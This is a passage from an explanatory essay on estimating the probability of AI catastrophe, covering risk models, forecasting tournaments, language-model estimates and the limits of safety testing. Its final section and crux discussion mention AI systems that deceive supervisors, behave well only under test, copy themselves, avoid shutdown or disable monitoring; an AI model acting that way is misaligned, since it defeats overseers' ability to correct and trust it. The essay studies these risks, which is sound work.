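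Despite its name, the survival model has the same basic form as Carlsmith's, because in both, catastrophe happens only if everything goes wrong. A different model could make survival depend on everything going right, with developers solving the technical problem, every company adopting the solution, and governments stopping anyone who refuses. With six such requirements, each 80% likely to be met, the risk would be 74%. A modeller therefore has to decide whether survival takes only one success or requires all of them, and that choice can matter more than the individual probabilities.

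### When safeguards fail together

Suppose there are four layers and each fails half the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together $0.5^4$, or 6.25%, of the time. If they always fail together, the figure is 50%. The general rule, with $F_1$ to $F_4$ standing for the failures, is

$$P(\text{all fail}) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\,P(F_3\mid F_1,F_2)\,P(F_4\mid F_1,F_2,F_3)$$

The 50% figures that Cappelen and colleagues use already take the earlier failures into account, so their 6.25% doesn't depend on the failures being independent. But a reader filling in the numbers can easily assume independence by mistake. They may write down 50% for oversight because that is how likely they think it is to work in general, forgetting that the question is about a world where nobody managed a ban and alignment has failed.

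One common cause is enough to make this error large. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless about AI, and each layer fails 10% of the time in the careful world and 90% of the time in the reckless one. Each layer still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is half of 65.6% plus half of 0.01%, or about 33%, which is about five times the figure for independent layers. The first layer's failure is strong evidence that the world is reckless, so while the first layer has a 50% chance of failing, the second, third and fourth have chances of 82%, 89% and 90% if all the layers before them have failed.

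A race between AI companies could easily be a common cause of this sort. It makes a ban harder to agree on and leaves less time for alignment research and for building oversight. Cappelen and colleagues also note that conflict between AI systems and people over resources or control weakens both alignment and oversight.

Failures can also make one another less likely. In a scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to ban further development, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. Had the safety system failed, the disaster might have led to a ban. So we can't assume that dependence between failures always raises the risk, though a shared cause such as a race probably does.

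Several researchers have put calculations like these into software. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns a version of Carlsmith's argument into a diagram with sliders. Users can enter their own estimates or those of experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation. The median result from the reviewers' estimates is 9.15%, but some reviewers didn't give a complete set of estimates because they didn't accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem. Users can also choose how much weight to give this argument compared with broader considerations, such as the record of past technologies.

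*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends models partly to settle arguments, citing a long dispute about what to do with old oil platforms off California. Once a model had made everyone's assumptions explicit, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. Those organisations could inspect the platforms, though. A model of AI risk can show two people that they disagree about the fifth premise, but it can't supply the evidence they need to resolve the disagreement.

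### Which average to use

The same software fits a curve to the differences between reviewers. On that curve, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% above 27%. Bates argues that a spread like this matters more than any single estimate.

Bates's method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks a survey respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, then multiplies the answers. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. Most of the resulting risks were low because one low answer makes the product low, however high the other answers are. For example, four steps at 60% and a fifth at 10% give 1.3%, even if the sixth step is certain.

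More than half of the simulated chains gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of at least 50%. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean, a kind of average based on multiplication that very low values can greatly reduce.

Critics object that 1.6% is not the probability of catastrophe that these results imply. Their arithmetic is hard to dispute. If 5% of the possibilities carry a risk of at least 50%, those alone contribute 2.5 percentage points. The ordinary mean, which Bates puts at perhaps around 15%, is the fair basis for a bet. Uncertainty about independent steps doesn't lower this mean either, because

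$$E[p_1p_2\cdots p_6] = E[p_1]\,E[p_2]\cdots E[p_6]$$

where $E$ stands for the ordinary average. The low headline figure comes from choosing a different average. Some people do prefer geometric means for combining the opinions of several forecasters, but that is a separate task from working out what one person should bet on, given all her uncertainty.

Another weakness, which Bates acknowledges, is that the simulation assumes the answers to different steps are unrelated, so it combines one person's view of alignment with another's view of whether people could stop a misaligned system. If the true probabilities rise and fall together, as in the reckless world above, the simulation gives the wrong spread and usually too low a mean. It also treats disagreement between respondents as a measure of how often each kind of world occurs, but 42 people who follow the subject are not a sample of possible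 worlds.

Bates is right that the mean can hide something important. Suppose an official is 90% confident that the risk is 0.1%, because she expects alignment to be easy, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is hard and the risk is 50%. Her mean is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 50\% \approx 5.1\%$$

Her median is 0.1%. A geometric mean would be about 0.2%.

If she has to decide today whether to pay for a precaution, she should use the mean. Say the catastrophe would cost 100 and the precaution, which removes the risk completely, costs 2. Doing nothing loses 5.1 on average, so the precaution is worth buying. The median would wrongly tell her that she was spending 2 to avoid an average loss of 0.1. (Whether anyone should treat extinction as a finite cost like this is a further question, about how to make decisions.)

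The median is the better answer if someone asks her what level of risk a conclusive study of alignment would probably find. If she can wait for that study before deciding, she needs the whole distribution. She would then buy the precaution only after bad news, at an average cost of 0.2, and otherwise accept a small risk that costs her 0.09 on average. The total is 0.29 instead of 2, so she could pay up to about 1.7 for the study and still come out ahead. This supports Bates's recommendation to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, provided the answer would arrive in time to affect the decision.

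### The chance that the argument is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the argument behind them is correct. Model uncertainty is the chance that the argument or model is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows that this chance can be much larger than a very small estimate, which makes the estimate unreliable.

Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with the argument sound or with it unsound, so

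$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A)$$

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. This gives

$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A scientific report supplies only $P(X\mid A)$. Suppose it puts the risk at one in a million, the argument is 99% likely to be sound, and the risk is 1% if it isn't. Then

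$$P(X) = 0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0001$$

or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the argument until it gives one in a billion would hardly change the total. Checking it until it was 99.9% likely to be sound would reduce the total about ninefold.

The problem is most obvious with extremely small estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which is about how courts should handle dangerous experiments, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a final estimate that low.

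Ord and colleagues argue that errors are common even in careful work. They cite research suggesting that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best. Hospitals get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

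Ord and colleagues suggest checking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly, and whether the calculations are correct. *AI Survival Stories* contains a small calculation error. Cappelen and colleagues say that someone who gives each of the four layers between a 5% and a 25% chance of working should put the chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, since 24% is the result for five layers. That error is easy to fix, but it is much harder to check the theory that capable systems tend to seek power, or to be sure that a model with four layers or six premises hasn't left out something decisive.

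The obvious objection to the formula is that the risk if the argument is unsound is itself a guess. In the example above, changing that guess from 1% to 10% raises the total to about one in 1,000, while changing it to one in 10,000 lowers the total to about two in a million. The result depends mostly on this guess rather than on the careful argument. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is generally even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw, but reply that crude values are enough to show that nobody should take one in a million at face value. That seems right, but it doesn't provide a trustworthy replacement for the reported number.

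The guess should at least be what a person would believe if she had never heard the argument. If an engineer finds a mistake in the proof that a bridge is safe, the bridge is still probably safe, because most bridges are. For AI, this fallback has to come from the disputed comparisons with past technologies and species, or from the vague feeling Garfinkel warned about, that strange dangers deserve a probability of something like 10%.

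A second, independent argument helps more than a better guess. Suppose two arguments each show that the risk is at most one in a million, and each has a 1% chance of being unsound. If they are independent, the chance that both are unsound is one in 10,000. If the risk is 1% when no argument is sound, adding the second argument lowers the total risk from about one in 10,000 to about two in a million. Two calculations that rely on the same assumption about AI are not independent, and they are no better than one if that assumption is false.

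Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. A reported risk of one in a million can't be much too high in absolute terms, so doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate. Doubt lowers the estimate when the argument says catastrophe is almost certain. Someone who thinks an argument for a 95% risk is 70% likely to be sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 5%, should estimate it at 68%.

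Estimates like Carlsmith's are in between, and doubt about the argument can raise or lower them. Suppose a reader gets 5% from his premises and thinks the argument has a 60% chance of being sound. If she believes that AI would otherwise turn out much like earlier technologies, she might put the risk at 1% in the case where the argument is unsound, for a total of 3.4%. If her main worry is that he has missed other routes to catastrophe, she might put the risk in that case at 20%, for a total of 11%.

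## Judging how much expert forecasts are worth

When neither past cases nor a step-by-step argument settles a probability, people often turn to forecasters. Both subject experts and superforecasters are worth asking. Superforecasters are generalists selected for their accuracy on short-range questions in past tournaments, and they have practice turning scattered evidence into a number. When researchers first compared the two groups in 2022, the experts' typical estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. It is still unclear which group deserves more trust.

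### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and experts together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts' knowledge, the superforecasters' skill and some prize money would produce agreement. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The participants made forecasts in four stages, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

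Prizes for accuracy were a problem, because nobody could collect one for correctly forecasting human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In a trial on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this worked as well as conventional scoring. But it assumes that the best way to predict other people's answers is to work out the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that anyone who enters a second tournament can look up the medians from the first and stay close to them.

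The median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter above 12% and another quarter below 0.25%. For extinction from any cause, the median was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. These figures are easy to confuse with the ones for AI, and Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives them as the AI figures at one point in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

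According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, hardly anyone changed their mind, even among the most active participants, who could earn money by persuading others. Some participants later blamed the format. They were arguing in comment threads under mostly anonymous usernames, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the details had faded from memory. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

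Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They argue that people weighing evidence impartially should have changed their forecasts, but people looking for support for their existing views might not have, especially on questions where no result will ever prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. In the tournament as a whole, the people best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk.

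This is weaker evidence against the worried participants than it looks. Low estimates were typical in this group, so participants who gave them could predict the group's views by assuming that others agreed with them. Overestimating other people's worry suggests that someone has mostly worried friends, but we can't infer from it whether those friends are wrong.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

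By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
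| AI scores on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI scores on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each line the experts' probability is two to four times the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They almost certainly weren't independent, since language models improving faster than expected could explain all of them. Counted as one surprise, the results favour the experts by something like 3 to 1.

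Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their own fields than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

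Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and such questions suit simple rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

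The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. It found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any existential risk. But the groups barely differed in accuracy, and 38 questions aren't many, so the institute could easily have missed a modest link. There is little other evidence. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on how well people forecast over long periods.

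More of the questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Bostrom has by then affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, with fewer people and much more conversation. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree study a question together, with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by effective altruists, members of a movement in which concern about existential risk is common. Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups does not measure expert opinion.

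The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of the participants who changed their forecasts said the arguments weren't the reason.

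The institute considered four explanations for the disagreement.

The most hopeful explanation for the disagreement was that the two sides hadn't understood each other. The evidence is mostly against this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader did notice that the worried group began its own summary with the point that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics left this out when summarising the worried group's position. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no sign that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

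Their different expectations about what would happen by 2030 explained very little of the gap. If they had explained most of it, events would soon show who was right.

Different expectations about the longer run explained much more. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the worried group). But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought AI systems were less likely to develop goals that threaten humanity, and society more likely to respond adequately. Some sceptics doubted that even a very advanced AI could easily kill everyone.

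The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The worried group gave a median 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a fall of at least half in the human population, or a severe drop in well-being. This suggests that many sceptics expect AI to go badly later rather than never. But this question covers a longer period and also includes outcomes that people could recover from, and we can't tell from the medians alone how much of the agreement comes from each change.

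The last explanation was that the groups have different views of the world, and the institute found good evidence for this too. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants started from what happened to large animals when humans arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader suggested that this may not be a difference in temperament, because someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while someone who predicts continuity can point to the record. That seems right, though long arguments about the future still deserve their poor reputation.

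The journal *Risk Analysis* has since published the study as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The study's failure to produce agreement is not very unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers about such collaborations in general. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% that nobody had, and 41% gave a complicated answer.

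### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes that would be settled by 2030, and the institute then calculated how useful each would be.

Suppose a person's probability of catastrophe is $p$, and she gives the crux a probability $q$ of being answered yes. If her beliefs are consistent, then

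$$p = q\,p_{\text{yes}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{no}}$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are what she would believe after each answer. The further she expects to move, the greater the value of the information to her. In an example the Forecasting Research Institute gives, a forecaster at 3% thinks there is a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people, but would stay at 3% whether or not it happened. For her, the question is worth nothing.

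One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that the best systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. By the formula, a negative answer would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%, and the average change, up or down, would be about 0.02 percentage points.

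Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 20% and gives the same finding a 25% chance. Her estimate would rise to 32% if the finding came and fall to 16% if it didn't. (Her numbers are invented.) She expects to stay at 20% on average, as the formula requires, but the sceptic, who is almost sure the finding won't come, expects her to end up at about 16%. A crux can be expected to narrow the gap between two people only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. If they agreed, neither could expect the gap to shrink, because each person's possible future beliefs must average out to the present one.

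This helps explain why, for the median pair of participants, one of the best cruxes would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between them. In the earlier tournament, the people most and least concerned about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so there was little near-term disagreement to resolve. Fast progress on benchmarks also needn't change many minds about extinction, because both groups already expected very capable AI eventually and neither treated most capability milestones as strong cruxes.

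Most of the cruxes run until 2030, so they can't be answered "no" before then. A "yes" could come earlier, but people might well dispute it. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report asked whether "avoiding shutdown" means only that copies can restart one another, or that a system can break into secure computing clusters and run there, which is far harder.

Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Taking respected colleagues seriously is sensible, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds, the group could hold its position long after the evidence has changed.

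### Newer estimates, and the questions behind them

More recent figures cover an even wider range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70% afterwards. This is hard to compare with the tournament because people who attend such an event are unlikely to be typical, and because the question was about what would follow from unimpeded AI development. Someone who expects governments to step in could consistently answer 70% to that and 5% to the question of what will actually happen.

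In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The question covers extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and has no deadline. The table shows how much the questions differ.

| Who answered | What they were asked about | Median |
|---|---|---|
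| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| Worried participants, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical participants, 2023 | The same | 0.12% |
| Sceptical participants, 2023 | Extinction, a population collapse or a severe drop in well-being within 1,000 years | 30% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
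| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development is unimpeded | 70% |
| Language models, 2026 | The same question as the AI researchers | 10% |

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have the same problem. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but didn't find it alarming, because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. At the end of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave probabilities for two outcomes that a headline writer could call "transformative AI". They gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as profoundly, but only a 3.75% chance that in some year by 2070 the world economy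 would be at least 15% larger than in any previous year.

### Agreement among language models

The language models' estimates varied far less than the researchers' did. The middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. Newer models' estimates were even closer together, but no higher overall. Loss of control over AI was named as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers.

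The language models' answer of 10% would be more impressive if it came from 241 people who had each examined the evidence separately. The models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which include surveys of experts on this question. Kauk notes that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

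There is a standard formula for how much this matters. If $n$ estimates are equally reliable and any two of their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging them is as good as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are worth about two independent estimates. With a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about ten. The narrow spread can't tell us what the correlation is, because an error that all the models share shifts every answer in the same direction and leaves the spread unchanged.

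More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. This might be because more capable models understand the danger better, or equally because they have absorbed more of what worried people have written. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their best estimate but raised the upper end of their stated range. Kauk suggests testing whether models give similar estimates when developers leave published figures out of the training data, which would help to separate these explanations.

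For now, the agreement among AI systems is useful mainly for showing what answer people get when they ask one about the risk. They are likely to get "about 10%" whichever product they use, and may take the matching answers for a consensus, which human experts don't have.

### Can anyone detect an overestimate of a rare risk?

A good track record would be a reason to trust a forecaster who can't fully explain her estimate. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use track records to identify people who overestimate rare risks.

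Forecasters commonly use the logarithmic score. If someone gives an event a probability of $p$, her score is $\ln p$ if it happens and $\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't, and higher is better. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters on questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always knows the true probability and reports it. The second does the same, except that she never reports less than 1%. They find that it would take on the order of a hundred million questions for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better average score. With the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

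However, Narayanan and Kapoor give the two forecasters different sets of questions. Most of the difference in scores then comes from luck, because one set may have been easier. In a tournament, people can answer the same questions, which changes the result greatly. The following calculation uses Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions, but they don't make it themselves.

Call the second forecaster's floor of 1% $\varepsilon$. The two give identical answers unless the true probability is below $\varepsilon$, so every other question cancels out. The better forecaster's average lead per question is

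$$\int_0^{\varepsilon}\left[p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\right]dp \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}$$

The variance of that lead also comes to about $\varepsilon^2/4$. To have a 95% chance of being ahead, she needs an average lead of 1.645 standard errors, so the number of questions is

$$N \approx \frac{1.645^2\,(\varepsilon^2/4)}{(\varepsilon^2/4)^2} = \frac{10.8}{\varepsilon^2} \approx 108{,}000$$

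That is about a thousand times fewer than a hundred million. Only around 1,000 of these questions have true probabilities under 1%, and the rest contribute nothing, so a researcher who asked only about rare events would need about 1,000. For the Brier score, the same method gives about 81,000 questions instead of a trillion.

A larger error is easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 1% with one who puts it at one in a million. Suppose each forecaster also used that probability for each of 300 similar, independent events, and none happened. The chance of that is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, if the first forecaster is right, and almost 100% if the second is, so the outcome is about 20 times as likely under the second forecast. If exactly one event had happened, that outcome would be about 500 times as likely under the first.

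Researchers can detect overestimates of rare risks when they have enough similar questions, but for AI extinction they don't. Asking a forecaster about 300 unlikely coups, epidemics and bank failures might well show that she says 1% too readily, but she could have that habit with coups and not with AI, or the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point separately, as part of the problem of choosing a reference class, and it is stronger than their argument from scoring.

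They also note that under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity and can never recover. They think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range. Strictly, the score encourages them to report the mean of their distribution, which is usually the right number for an immediate decision.

The form of the question may matter more than the scoring. In a survey of the public, the institute asked some people for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others as odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The answers in odds were lower by a factor of about a million. An institute staff member thought tournament participants would be less affected, since many experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between 3% and 0.38%.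 Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

### Who becomes a forecaster

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the people who estimate AI risk are disproportionately the people who worry about it. Many researchers enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, which also gives them reason to think it could do so for the worse. Among people who work on AI safety, a high P(doom) can also be a sign of commitment. The tournament data lend some support to this suspicion, since 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

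The high dropout rate among experts may have made this worse. One reader of the tournament announcement argued that spending months debating the end of the world with strangers is a natural hobby for a superforecaster but an odd choice for a working scientist. The scientists who stay may be unusually open to strange ideas. The same reader suggested recruiting academics from unrelated fields, who would find the commitment just as odd, to see how much of the gap comes from the kind of person who agrees to take part.

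Superforecasters are also a selected group, and the way they were selected could lower their estimates. They earned the title on questions that mostly ran for two years or less, a period in which things usually change little. Forecasters who expect little change do well in such tournaments, but that habit would be a serious handicap in predicting a rare break with the past. When AI progressed quickly, superforecasters predicted its progress less accurately than the experts did. But selecting for accuracy doesn't always produce low estimates. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, gives higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster does.

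We have no reason to expect these biases to cancel out, leaving the truth somewhere between 0.38% and 3%. If we know why a group might lean one way, we have a reason to give its average less weight, but we still don't know how far to adjust the number.

### Why give a number at all

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that a single probability is the wrong format for AI risk, because the uncertainty comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a six-sided die that has a star on one side and might have one on three others. You could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are of rolling a star, because only one star is certain, and 4/6 if asked how plausible a star is. Reporting both numbers shows how much you don't know. For AI extinction, though, the lower number might be close to zero and the upper one close to one, a range that would accurately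 reflect the uncertainty but give a reader little information.

Forecasters have a good practical case for giving probabilities anyway. The usual alternative is a word such as "negligible" or "unlikely", which readers interpret in widely different ways. Numbers also expose contradictions that people would probably miss if they used only words. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a major AI-assisted attack on the power grid, and says that such an attack would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. Those statements can't all be true, because the last two imply a risk of at least one in 100,000.

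Repeated forecasts can also show how opinion responds to news. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure was 45% in late January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. Unlike forecasts of extinction, forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do by 2030 will eventually be tested in this way.

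## Drawing conclusions from tests on today's systems

Researchers can already learn something about AI by testing today's systems. But these tests take place in limited settings, and the fear is about more capable systems with a real opportunity to take control. Car makers can test under conditions much closer to the ones they worry about. Their test crashes are a good guide to real ones, a steering fault will probably show up on a quiet road, and a fault they miss usually leads to a few accidents and a recall. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky explains why he thinks AI safety research doesn't work like this, though he wishes it did.

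Part of Karnofsky's explanation is that good behaviour may be an act, as with the doping cyclist, or may end when people lose their power, as with King Lear's daughters. He also gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to turn on their emission controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on the road and by working out what the device in the engine did. Neither method is easy to apply to AI. Nobody should give a system a real chance to overpower humanity to see whether it would, and developers can't read a trained model the way an engineer reads a control program.

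When Karnofsky wrote, few AI systems seemed able to deceive their supervisors at all, so researchers were like doctors who could experiment only on mice. That soon changed, as the incidents of 2026 show. But he also worried that methods that keep human-level systems honest might fail on far more capable ones, possibly without any visible sign, and that worry still applies.

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, because AI advances faster than evidence about it accumulates. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data isn't neutral, since serious harm may arrive first. The dilemma is milder for measures that are easy to reverse. In 2025, for example, several companies couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. If better tests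 later show that the models were harmless, the companies can remove the safeguards.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A single success shows that a model can do something. To show that it will never do something, a tester has to rule it out even in situations she didn't try. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) calls this an evidence-of-absence problem. Getting 99.9% of answers right may be a good result, but whether the model ever does something catastrophic depends on the other 0.1%.

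Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each run, and a tester sees no failures in $n$ independent runs. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred clean runs rule out failure rates above about 1%. To rule out rates above one in a million, a tester needs about three million clean runs. Even that may not be enough, because at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. If each of them did one run, a failure rate of one in a million would produce about 700 failures a week. That would be alarming if the failures were attempts to disable monitoring, rather than something trivial like wrong dates.

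Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Demonstrating that by flying would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand aircraft in the air day and night. Aircraft makers instead analyse the specific ways a design could fail. Navaie treats the aviation target only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable failure data or well-defined list of failures, and its behaviour changes over time.

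The rule of three million runs also depends on assumptions that are doubtful for AI:

- **The runs are independent.** If the three million runs are small variations on 3,000 situations, and the system does much the same thing each time a situation comes up, the tester has roughly 3,000 runs. Her bound is then one in a thousand.
- **The tests resemble real use.** Clean runs answering customers' emails say little about a system with the passwords to a company's servers.
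- **The failure rate stays the same.** A new version of the model, or new instructions, may bring a new rate.
- **The tester notices every failure.** If she notices only half, she needs six million clean runs. If she always misses one type of failure, no number of runs will rule it out.

The bound of $3/n$ reflects only the test results, and knowing how a system works can justify more trust in it. People trust a pocket calculator without running it three million times because they know how it works. Developers have little such knowledge about AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) explains that training fits a model's internal structure to data, so developers have no blueprint from which to predict what the model will do.

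Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe, and compares testing to drug trials, which can't cover every patient but still make claims about drugs more reliable. Independent checks would help too, but in a pilot survey of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited one for its main claim. Such a small sample is weak evidence that no alignment papers do, and the interval Navaie reports for the share that do runs up to 27.8%.

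### What a passed test is worth

Most tests of whether a system is misaligned give a probability rather than a proof, and how far a pass should move that probability depends on how often misaligned systems would pass too. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is misaligned, and an aligned system would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If a misaligned one would pass 30% of the time, then after a pass the probability that the system is misaligned is

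$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 7\%$$

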